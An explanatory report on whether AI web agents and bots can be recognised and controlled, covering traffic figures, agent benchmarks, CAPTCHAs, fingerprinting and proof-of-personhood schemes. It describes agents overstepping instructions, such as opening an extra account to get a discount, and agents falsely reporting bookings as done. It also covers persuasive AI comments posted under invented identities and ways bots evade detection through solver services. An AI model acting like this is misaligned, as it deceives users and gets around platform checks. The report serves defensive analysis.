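# Whether bots can be controlled once they can do most of what people do online

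## What are bots, and what would it mean to control them?

A bot is software that acts online without a person performing each step. Search engines use bots called crawlers to fetch web pages so that people can search them later. Shops use bots to watch competitors' prices, and ticket touts use them to buy concert seats as soon as they go on sale. Programmers set the steps of older bots in advance, and websites could keep out many of these bots with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. An AI agent is a bot in which an AI model chooses the steps towards a goal that someone has stated in ordinary language. AI agents make CAPTCHAs less effective because they use the same browsers and fill in the same forms as people do.

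A script for booking a flight might open one airline's search page, type LHR into the first box and LIS into the second, press the search button, read the first price on the list and, if it is below £150, go on to the payment form. Its programmer wrote each step for that website. If the airline moves the button or adds a pop-up about luggage, the script stops or presses the wrong thing.

With an AI agent, the traveller types a goal, such as "get me to Lisbon on Friday morning for under £150, aisle seat if possible", and nobody writes down the steps. Ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding, sends the model this goal with a picture or the text of the current page. The model returns an action, such as clicking on the date field. The scaffolding carries out the click in the browser and sends back the resulting page. This repeats until the agent has a booking or gets stuck. If a pop-up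 about luggage appears, the model processes it like any other page.

No agreed line separates agents from other software. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) suggest four properties that come in degrees: how complex the system's goal is, how complex its surroundings are, how far it makes and revises its own plan, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. They rate an assistant that books flights as moderately agentic, but say much depends on whether it works through channels built for programs or can use the internet freely through its user's browser. This difference also affects control, because a company that builds a channel for programs can close it.

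In this example, the traveller is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the bot and could be held responsible for it, here perhaps the company that sells the agent as a service. The airline's website is the platform, the service on which the bot acts. The user and operator can be the same person, as when someone runs an agent on a laptop at home.

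### Where control can take hold

Reading a web page takes only software that sends a request and a network address where the website can send its reply. Doing something on a website usually takes an account as well. To open one, many platforms require a phone number, to which they text a code. Buying something also requires a card or another means of payment.

Each of these parts has a supplier who can attach conditions to it. An AI company can train its model to refuse certain jobs, a hosting company can cut off an address, a platform can close an account, and phone companies and banks can decline a customer. Abusers have ways around all of these controls. They can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use outside its maker's control, or buy stolen accounts. They also routinely send their traffic through other people's addresses in other countries, according to HUMAN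 Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which draws on traffic the company saw at customers of its bot-detection business. Reading is harder to control than buying, because a bot that buys something has to get past four or five companies that could refuse it, while a bot that only reads pages may need neither an account nor a card.

Controlling a bot requires five abilities: recognising it, tying it to its operator, limiting what it does, stopping it, and penalising someone if it causes harm. A company can have one of these abilities without the others. A website may be certain that a visitor is automated but not know whose bot it is, or be wrong about whose it is. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests sent under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity did not come from those companies' machines. Limiting a bot is milder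 than banning it. For example, an airline might allow an agent ten fare searches a minute and one held seat at a time. A platform can stop an account within seconds, but the person who ran it may escape a penalty if they are in a country whose courts will not act.

A single bot rarely does much damage. One fake review hardly moves a restaurant's rating, and one airline seat reserved but never paid for costs little. Bots do harm in large numbers, usually through a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by creating many accounts or identities. (The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.) Platforms set most of their limits per account, such as one vote, one free trial or four tickets. An operator with 500 accounts gets 500 votes or 2,000 tickets without exceeding any limit the platform can check, and if the platform closes one account, 499 remain.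 To defend itself, the platform has to discover that one operator runs all 500. The second ability, tying bots to an operator, is therefore more useful here than judging any single account. People can mount Sybil attacks by hand, and some do for pay, but software does it more cheaply, and an AI agent can give every account its own habits and writing style.

### Three cases

An airline may have three quite different bots on its website in the same afternoon.

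The first is an open agent. It identifies itself, books one seat for the traveller who asked for it and pays with her card. The airline can easily recognise it and find its operator. Any dispute will be about whether the airline may turn the agent away, and on what terms it must let the agent in.

An abusive bot works for someone who means to misuse the service, for instance by holding hundreds of seats through hundreds of accounts to resell them. It hides what it is, so control tends to fail first at recognizing it. General-purpose agents already do such work. One of these is OpenClaw, which people run for themselves. HUMAN Security's researchers looked at traffic from OpenClaw installations that their owners had left exposed to the internet. Some were faking referrals from social media to simulate public interest, and others were rapidly guessing the locations of hidden directories on websites.

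An agent can also exceed its instructions when its user and operator are both honest. For example, an agent told to stay under £150 might find no such fare and open a second account in the user's name to claim a discount for new customers. AI companies have had similar incidents with their own agents, some much more serious. In these cases, the most important thing is how fast someone can stop the agent. It is far from obvious whether to penalise the user, the operator or the company that made the model.

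The airline may be unable to tell the three apart from what happens on its pages. A quick tour of the products followed by a purchase could be a shopping assistant or a fraud. HUMAN Security notes that bots with different intentions can behave the same way. The company sells a product based on this observation, but the observation is sound. A rule against all bots would therefore block the honest traveller's agent along with the tout's.

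### How much of the web's traffic is automated

On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported that automated systems now made 57.5% of requests. Prince had expected bots to overtake people in 2027, and he called the classification behind the figures "a bit messy".

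A request is a message that a browser or other program sends to a server to fetch one file. Counting requests does not measure how many people are online or how long they stay. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public dashboard, labels the 57.5% figure "Share of HTTP requests for HTML pages", so it excludes the images, scripts and other files that make up the rest of a website. Excluding them raises the bots' share, because a person's browser fetches dozens of these files along with the page, whereas a crawler often fetches only the text.

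People still make far more requests overall than bots do. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's own data, puts bots at 34.79% of requests in June 2026, the month of the announcement, and 35.49% in the third quarter, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The September figure was 36.15%, but most of that month's rise happened on September 24, in the United States, Germany and Singapore at once. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, which seems more likely than a sudden increase in bot traffic, and recommends using the quarterly figure. Websites have also become much less open to crawlers, which received errors for 37% of their requests in the third quarter, up from 14% a year earlier, although these errors also include requests for pages that no longer exist.

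Bots had also led on HTML pages before June 2026. Cloudflare (2025) reported that bots unconnected with AI made half of all requests for HTML pages in January 2025, seven percentage points more than people did, and that the gap reached 25 points in early June. People's share had recovered to 47% by December 2, still less than the combined share of all bots, including AI bots and Google's crawler. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thales, a French security company, dates bots' overtaking of people to 2023 and puts bots at 53% of traffic in its 2026 report. Thales counts traffic at the sites it defends, where automated abuse is most common, and nobody sees traffic across the whole web.

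Prince attributed the 2026 crossing to AI agents. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that agents are the smallest category in Cloudflare's own data, and that most AI traffic comes from crawlers gathering text to train models, which is the traffic Cloudflare wants to charge for. The evidence doesn't show that Prince lied, but it does support the point about agents. In the third quarter of 2026, by TechnologyChecker's reading of Cloudflare's labels, training made up 47.62% of AI crawling and visits prompted by a user's request only 3.66%. Those labels depend on the purpose each bot declares, so they may miss agents that work inside a user's ordinary browser.

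Traffic from AI agents is also said to have grown by 7,851% in a year, a figure Osmonbekov repeated in *Fortune* in July 2026. It comes from HUMAN Security's March 2026 report and compares 2025 with 2024 across the company's own customers. That would be a roughly eightyfold increase, but according to the report it started "from a very low base". In December 2025, agents and agent-driven browsers produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is itself only part of automated traffic. A company spokesman gave a higher figure in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), about 2% of all the online traffic the company observes. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the written report deserves more trust because it defines its categories.

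The same data show that agents mostly browsed in 2025. About 77% of their activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% at the checkout. The checkout activity is new, however, and HUMAN Security describes agents completing purchases as largely theoretical before 2025.

Machines will almost certainly make up a growing share of traffic, if only because one errand can set off so many requests. In TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026), Prince compares a person who checks five shops for a camera with an agent that might check 5,000. Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, told investors in August that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years, but added that his predictions had been wrong before. Even if he is right, most of those requests would be errands for people, so the number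 would be a poor measure of abuse.

### What agents can do online, and where they fail

Agents still fail at many of the tasks researchers set them on live websites. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing products and planning trips. The criteria for success were fixed beforehand, but agents could choose their own route and result. They struggled to deliver results that were complete, well supported and usable. A larger test, WebRetriever, has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, and people check the results. *WebFovea* (2026) reproduces its standings as of October: 47% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 28% for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and 9% to 11% for agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The list doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so 47% is better read as a minimum for what the best agents can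 do.

Tasks that change something on a website look harder. *ClawBench* (2026) tested eight models in the spring on 153 tasks across 144 real platforms. The models had to make purchases, book appointments and apply for jobs, which meant filling in long forms from documents the user supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks. Newer models would presumably do better.

Bots score higher when researchers control the test environment. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 67.2% and 70.4% for two of its models on WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 tasks on websites that researchers host themselves. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several leading models have reported scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use. It also warns that published success rates for web agents are often inflated and that results vary a good deal from one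 run to the next.

*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) suggests how such inflation arises. Its test checked the website's database as well as the agent's own report, and found that in some runs the agent reported success when the shopping cart was empty or the booking had never been submitted. Five models scored between 12.8 and 33.1 percentage points lower than their makers had reported from live websites. Some of that drop may come from running the test offline, and the models were small. Still, a false report of success is worse for the user than an admitted failure, because a traveller may not learn until she reaches the airport that her booking was never made.

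Long tasks fail because every step is another chance to go wrong, as Toner and colleagues pointed out when agents were much weaker. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, a booking that takes 30 steps succeeds about 55% of the time. At 99.5%, it succeeds about 86% of the time, so a small gain in reliability can make an agent good enough for people to use. Other obstacles lie outside the model. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents cannot take a full part in the online economy until someone settles how they pay and who is liable for what they do.

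These failure rates limit honest use far more than abuse. Few travellers will trust an agent with a credit card if it fails half the time, but an operator who wants fake accounts can have the same agent try 10,000 times and keep the 5,000 accounts it succeeds in creating.

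## Can websites still tell bots from people?

Websites can still recognise many AI agents, but the best results come from experiments, and the defences that websites commonly install let a good number of agents through. Those defences rely on three kinds of evidence, which came into use one after another. Puzzles test what a visitor can do. Risk scores, computed in the background, use a visitor's connection, browser and past activity to estimate how likely a visit is to be automated or abusive. Fingerprints are patterns in a browser's properties, or in typing, scrolling and mouse movement, that help to identify who or what is visiting. The three overlap, since risk scores often draw on fingerprints, and some services show a puzzle only to visitors with a poor score.

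### Puzzles

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person questions a machine and tries to tell it from a human. In a CAPTCHA, a program questions the visitor instead, by setting a task such as copying distorted letters or picking out every square with a traffic light in it, and checks the answer. If the answer is right, the company that supplies the puzzle issues a token, a short code that the visitor's browser sends to the website as proof of passing.

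The idea behind CAPTCHAs was economic, according to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026). The task should take a person little effort but be expensive for software, so that registering accounts or submitting forms at machine speed costs a lot. Solving one puzzle to open an account takes a person a few seconds, but opening 10,000 accounts requires solving 10,000 puzzles.

A puzzle can tell bots from people only while machines are bad at solving it. Over two decades, designers moved from distorted text to images, audio, equations and small games, and machine learning could eventually solve many of them (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Recent puzzles often require the visitor to do something, such as drag a piece into place, which is harder for agents. *HLL* (2026) tested models on ten families of interactive puzzle. Several models copied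 out text perfectly or almost perfectly, but even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made mistakes when it had to select icons in a given order. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents puzzles on which the agents available last February did far worse than people. The agents often found the right part of the screen but then took the wrong action, such as pressing the submit button when they needed to drag something. Allowing them more steps and a bigger budget did not help.

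Stronger models have come out since, but a strong model can still get stuck. In September 2026 Anthropic published a security report that included the transcript of an agent trying to pick the one shape that did not match the others. According to Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), the agent ran on a model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it, yet it kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. The story was widely reported, under headlines such as Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026), but one transcript doesn't show how often the model fails. In the same month Rijo wrote that software now passes CAPTCHAs faster than people do. Both accounts can be true, because puzzles differ so much in difficulty.

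Bot operators hardly need capable models to get past CAPTCHAs, because they can pay others to solve the puzzles. Fayolle and colleagues mention CAPTCHA farms, where underpaid workers solve puzzles on behalf of bots. Commercial solver services also do this for less than a cent a puzzle, using people, software or a mixture. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tried seven of these services on their own test websites. Each service succeeded in all 100 attempts at every ordinary puzzle that it accepted, usually within two minutes and sometimes within ten seconds. The services had trouble only with the hardest setting of one CAPTCHA supplier, hCaptcha. Five did not offer to solve hCaptcha at all, and one of the other two solved the hardest version 58% of the time.

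A correct answer therefore shows that a person or program solved the puzzle, perhaps on another continent, but it is poor evidence of who or what is visiting the website.

### Risk scores

Puzzles also annoy customers, some of whom leave. For both reasons, suppliers have shifted towards scoring visitors in the background. The most common product, Google's reCAPTCHA v3, shows the visitor nothing. It gives each visit a score between 0.0 and 1.0, where a high score means the visitor is probably a person, and the website's owner decides what to do with the score. The default is to accept anything above 0.5. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major bot-detection services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3. The number of websites with such a service must be higher, since many put it only on their login or sign-up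 pages.

Google keeps reCAPTCHA's scoring formula secret because abusers could otherwise work backwards from it. Fayolle and colleagues list cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour among the signals reCAPTCHA analyses. Google Cloud says that its newer models separate agents from other traffic, then weigh the sequence of a visitor's actions, the reputation of the signed-in account and behaviour over time. A traveller who has held an airline account for six years and reads a few pages before booking would presumably score better than a browser with no history that reaches the payment page 40 times in an hour.

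Such a score relies on ordinary visitors showing signs that abusers cannot easily get. This seems partly right. The seven solver services that did so well on puzzles got past reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average. Three never got past it, and the best succeeded 63% of the time. But if a website lets visitors retry, a 23% success rate means a little over four attempts per success, which slows an operator with 500 accounts but does not stop them.

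Ousat and colleagues see a more basic problem. A score that lets ordinary people in without extra steps has to rely on signals they already have, and abusers can acquire those signals too. Once they had been acquired, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost to each further attempt in the researchers' tests. The tests covered a handful of test websites and one desktop browser, and Google may well catch more on a busy online shop, where it has more activity to compare. Google has since moved reCAPTCHA into a wider anti-fraud product, which now includes a check through the visitor's phone. But any formula that relies on the same kind of signal would still have the basic problem.

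Risk scores are even weaker against an agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent that opens a second account to claim a new customer's discount may be working for a traveller with a clean record. Google Cloud acknowledges that a trusted identity is not enough to stop an agent that has been compromised or gone rogue, so it wants to check the agent's actions as well.

### Fingerprints of browser and behaviour

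A browser gives every website information that helps pages display properly, including its version, the screen size, the time zone and the installed fonts. Few visitors share the same combination. Simple bots stand out because they fetch pages without a real browser and cannot run the code that collects these details. More elaborate bots use a browser but leave signs of automation in its settings. AI agents often run in the same browsers as people, so it was unclear how much of this evidence they would leave.

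In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether websites can tell bots from people. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and gave each visitor a separate copy so they knew who had produced each recording. Seven agents used the site: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 runs, divided equally among the three tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 recordings.

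The researchers derived 418 features of the browser and 50 of behaviour from these recordings. They trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, on 80% of the recordings and had it sort the rest into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They measured success with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of recordings assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall *R* is the share of recordings belonging to a class that are assigned to it. A perfect classifier scores 1. In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

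| Features used | F1, same tasks in training and testing | F1, tested on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The browser features failed mainly at telling agents apart. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude produced identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, because the fingerprint largely describes the machine. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this result because the students used their own computers and the agents used others, so the classifier could succeed by telling computers apart. An agent that a student runs on her own laptop, in her own browser, could look much like the student, and many people will use agents this way.

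Mouse movement and typing distinguished the agents from the students. A person pushes a mouse across a desk, which leaves a continuous, slightly curved trail of positions. The agents' software sent each click straight to its target, so the pointer appeared on the button without crossing the page. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude usually filled a whole field at once. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys one by one, but with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Small inconsistencies also revealed agents. ChatGPT Agent, for example, sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac and then pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

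In the right-hand column of the table, the behaviour-only classifier's score fell as low as 0.63 on a task that was not in its training data, because filling in a flight form and writing a forum post involve different movements. Adding browser features restored most of the lost performance. But the same machines appeared in both training and testing, so some of that improvement probably came from recognising the machines, which would not help a website whose visitors use millions of different ones.

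Detection can also come too late. The behaviour-only classifier needed about three minutes of activity to perform at its best, but the agents typically finished their tasks within three minutes. With both kinds of feature, one minute was enough. By then, a shop could still hold back an order before it ships, but it would be too late to keep an agent from reading prices.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent the seven agents back to the website. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by the name it gave. FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent, because it had learned from recordings of the same agents on the same website, and it has no category for any other agent. Cloudflare's free tools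 are also aimed largely at crawlers, and Wang and colleagues did not test its paid products. Still, the results show that the owner of a small website should not expect the free tools to keep agents out.

Fayolle and colleagues also found that websites' defences can fail to stop bots the websites could detect. They set up nine websites, each with one or more common defences, and visited them with 12 tools, six of them AI agents. They looked only at what a website can learn before the visitor does anything: the network address, the way the browser sets up its encrypted connection, and the browser's properties. Across the 1,370 visits made with a full browser, the address alone identified the tool about 60% of the time, the encrypted connection 45%, the browser's properties 93%, and all three together 99.3%. Yet OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got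 through every defence on every website.

Several agents offer a stealth mode, but turning it on often made them easier to detect, because it introduced contradictions that ordinary browsers do not have. The 99.3% figure is weak evidence of how often the method would mistake a member of the public for a bot, because the people in this study were the researchers themselves, browsing by hand on two laptops. It is still good evidence that tools differ from one another.

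Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined network evidence with behaviour to tell six agents, several older crawlers and human visitors apart with 100% accuracy on their own test website. After a visitor's first three requests, though, their classifier's F1 score was only a little above 0.6. A website that wants to classify visitors as they arrive has much less evidence to use than the 100% figure suggests.

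Some detectors fail for the simpler reason that they have only two labels. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to sort visits into people and bots, then gave them sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four labelled between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added a third label, "agent", the classifiers they tested identified every one of these sessions. A third label would let the airline from the first section send agents to a page meant for them instead of blocking them or treating them as people.

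A real website probably wouldn't match the perfect result. The recordings of people came from a public collection in which they were solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude was filling in forms and reading articles, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish the tasks. The older bots were simulated. Choudhary and colleagues also traced the signal to the software that operated the browser and found no sign that the model's reasoning contributed to it. A software update could therefore stop this kind of detection from working, even if nobody intended to evade it.

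*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentShield, a system from October 2026 that gathers better evidence by changing a form while the visitor fills it in. It then measures mouse movement, how long each key is pressed and how long the visitor takes to react to each field. In the researchers' own stress test, published in November, an agent built to evade detection could pass every check in their benchmark. Success against agents that are not trying to hide is therefore a poor guide to success against a determined abuser.

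### What false alarms do to ordinary visitors

A detector with a small error rate can still block a lot of people, because on most pages people outnumber the bots it is meant to catch. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 visits, 5% from unwanted bots and the rest from people, and its detector catches 95% of the bot visits. It blocks 47,500 bot visits and misses 2,500. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 950,000 visits from people, that adds 9,500 blocked visits, and one in six of all blocked visits is from a person. If it wrongly blocks 10%, that adds 95,000, and two in three blocked visits are from people.

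In general, if bots make up a share *b* of visits, the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of people, then the share of blocked visits that belong to people is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

The result depends heavily on *b*, the share of visits that come from bots. If concert tickets go on sale and half of a million visits are bots, the same detector, still with a 1% false-alarm rate, blocks 475,000 bots and 5,000 people, so only about one blocked visitor in a hundred is a person. A ticket seller might reasonably accept that for ten minutes. To do equally well on an ordinary day, when 5% of visits are bots, the detector would have to block only about 0.05% of people by mistake, or one in 2,000.

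None of the fingerprinting studies comes close to demonstrating such a rate. In FP-Agent's main test, the classifier made no mistakes when it used both kinds of feature, but it was tested on only about 109 recordings, a fifth of the 546. If an error doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is nearly 3%. At 3%, more than a third of the visitors blocked in the first example would be people. The real uncertainty is larger because each student contributed several recordings, so the recordings aren't independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take a test on about 6,000 people with no mistakes.

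Undergraduates are also easy to recognise as human. A blind person who uses a screen reader may never touch a mouse, and someone with a tremor moves it unusually. A password manager fills in a field all at once, and people who dictate enter whole sentences without pressing a key. All of this looks a little like the behaviour of the agents in the recordings. A detector trained mostly on young people with ordinary laptops could therefore have a high false-alarm rate for disabled visitors even if its overall rate is low.

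Blocking is the harshest response to a doubtful score. A website can instead ask for another check, slow the visitor down or hold an order for review, so that a false alarm does less harm. But if the extra check is a puzzle that a solver service will pass, it also makes missing a bot more harmful.

### Where the evidence is a piece of writing

Readers and volunteer moderators on a discussion site have none of this technical evidence. They see only a comment and the history of the account that posted it, and a 150-word comment gives little evidence of whether a bot wrote it. Bots do harm there by being persuasive or numerous.

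Over several months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent. They used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, sex and politics of the person being answered from that person's earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After an outcry about consent, the researchers decided not to publish.

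Their draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, judging by a marker that members award to comments that persuade them. It also reported that no member had said they suspected the accounts of using AI. The second finding matters more here, but it is less striking than it sounds. The forum's rules forbid members to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith, so some may have had doubts and said nothing. The researchers had also read the comments before posting them, which would have removed the clumsiest. An abuser could do the same for his most important accounts.

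Even better detection of AI-written text would not reliably separate bots from people. Many people now use a model to fix their grammar or write in a second language, so a machine-written comment can still express the view of the person who posted it. An account's history is more useful, especially when compared with the histories of other accounts. Forty accounts that were opened in the same week, post at the same hours and join the same arguments suggest a single operator, even if each comment reads well by itself. Spotting this pattern requires data from across the whole site, which moderators of a single forum don't have.

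Reddit can see more about accounts than its moderators can, including connection and device data. It banned the Zurich accounts and said it had detected many of them, which implies that it missed some. It has since begun asking accounts that look automated to verify that a person is behind them.

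## Can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

People can prove to a website that they are human without giving a name, and cryptographers have been developing ways to do this since the 1980s. But the proofs show different things, and a person can pass almost any of them on to a bot. In the table, a passkey is a login that a person approves by unlocking a device, device attestation is a signed statement that a phone or computer is genuine, and a personhood credential shows that an issuer has counted its holder as one person.

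| Proof | What the website learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey or face unlock | Someone probably unlocked a device | How many accounts that person runs |
| Device attestation | The device is genuine and runs approved software | Whether anyone is holding it |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person, counted once | Who the person is, and who is using the account now |
| Identity document | The holder's name | Who is using the account now |

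### Proof that someone is there

Reddit's new check for suspicious accounts is among the mildest a platform can choose. Under a policy that chief executive Steve Huffman announced on March 25, 2026, if an account shows signs of automation but Reddit isn't sure, it may ask for confirmation that a person is behind the account (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted bots get a visible "[App]" label, and Reddit continues to remove harmful ones, about 100,000 accounts a day on average. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* adds that Reddit accepts passkeys and Apple's Face ID for now, and may restrict accounts that fail. Huffman said the requests would be rare, and he has no plans to act against AI-written posts as long as a person is behind the account.

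A passkey is a pair of long numbers called keys. The private key stays with the user, on a phone or in a password manager, and the website holds the public key. To check the user, the website sends a random number. The phone asks for a face, fingerprint or PIN, then signs the number with the private key, and the website verifies the signature with the public key. The face scan stays on the phone, so the website doesn't learn whose face it was.

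Reddit doesn't learn how many accounts that person has, either. It acknowledges in its announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". An operator with 500 accounts can create 500 passkeys and, at ten seconds each, approve them all in under an hour and a half. He may not need to touch anything, because he can write software that signs the number without waiting for a person, and a website usually cannot check whether the software waited.

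The check interrupts a careless bot, and a person who was wrongly suspected only has to glance at a phone. Reddit's users were more worried about what might come next. PPC Land reports that several threatened to leave if Reddit ever made identity checks compulsory. One said she had lost an Instagram account after being wrongly flagged and couldn't get it back even after sending in videos of herself. Users also noticed that Reddit would count their accusations as evidence, so a hostile group could report people with unpopular opinions until they had to verify themselves. Huffman's post gave no specific safeguard against that.

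### Proof that the phone is genuine

Device attestation makes it harder to fake a phone in software. The manufacturer puts a key in a protected part of the device, where the owner cannot change it. At a website's request, the device uses this key to sign a description of its hardware and software. The website can then reject devices that send no description or one that doesn't meet its requirements.

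In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have made this available to every website. A website could have asked a visitor's browser for a signed description before deciding how to treat the visit. 9to5Google listed the proposed uses, which included detecting fake engagement on social media and accounts created in bulk. After an outcry, Google (2023) announced in November that its Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Apple had already shipped a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens. The journalist Thomas Claburn, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), thought Apple's scheme was less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's browser than Chrome.

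Google returned to device attestation in April 2026 with Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which now includes reCAPTCHA. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes a challenge for suspicious visits, meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable". heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a risky order at checkout. The website shows a QR code, the visitor scans it with a phone, and Google checks the phone and reports the result to the website. An honest traveller's agent could fill in the airline's booking form, and the traveller could scan the code to let the booking through. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* still listed the challenge as a preview in July, so probably few websites depend on it yet.

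Critics call this the 2023 proposal under another name. Doctorow (2026) argues this for the EFF, an American digital-rights group, in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible...*. Kushnir (2026), who sells a competing CAPTCHA, adds in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged* that Google had to defend its earlier proposal in public but simply put this one on sale. They are right that the mechanism is the same, since access again depends on a statement about the device that its owner cannot edit. But the new check does less. The 2023 proposal would have examined the computer a person was browsing on, and the EFF feared that websites would use it to refuse anyone with an ad blocker. Fraud Defense examines a phone, and only when a visit triggers a challenge that the website has chosen to use. It could still spread quickly, because Google says it already protects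 over 14 million domains.

The check confirms that a genuine phone is present, but bot operators can buy phones. Kushnir expects them to point cheap Android phones at screens and estimates that a suitable phone costs about $30. If the phone passes one check a day for a year, each check costs about 8 cents. At 100 checks a day, the cost falls below a tenth of a cent per check, which is less than many solver services charge. The check therefore deters operators only if Google limits how often one phone can pass. To do that, Google has to recognise phones it has checked before, which means it could also record the websites where each phone's owner was checked.

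Kushnir objects to this kind of tracking. According to InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA*, the websites that use reCAPTCHA are now legally responsible for their visitors' personal data and decide how to use it, while Google processes it for them. This change doesn't reduce what the phone reveals. Kushnir also passes on a security worker's warning that people who get used to scanning codes on websites will scan a criminal's code too.

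People who run Android without Google's software face a more immediate problem, because on Android the check requires Google Play Services, a Google software package that most Android phones include. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported in May that phones running GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, would fail by default. Kushnir notes that journalists, lawyers and activists use GrapheneOS because they need the protection.

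On its support page, Google calls the phone check experimental and offers picture or sound puzzles to anyone who cannot complete it. This lets those people in, but it also weakens the check, because a bot can request a picture puzzle too and send it to a solver service. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA challenge* (McNeal, 2026) reports the same alternative for another check that Google is testing, in which visitors make hand gestures at a webcam. A determined bot operator can avoid both new checks as long as the puzzles remain available, but if Google removes the puzzles, some people will have no way in.

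### Counting each person once

Passkeys and genuine phones do little against Sybil attacks, because one person can have plenty of both. To enforce a limit of four tickets per person, a ticket seller has to know whether two accounts belong to different people. A personhood credential is meant to show this without showing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements: the issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to trace or link what the holder does with it on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

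*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) shows why a trusted authority has to make sure each person is counted only once. If the members of a network know each other only through messages, and no such authority certifies them, they cannot in general tell whether two members are the same person. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails once there are enough fake members to vouch for each other. The network could make everyone solve a hard computing problem at the same moment, but a party with 500 times the minimum computing power could still pass as 500 members. The issuer of a personhood credential avoids this problem by checking something offline that is hard for one person to have two of.

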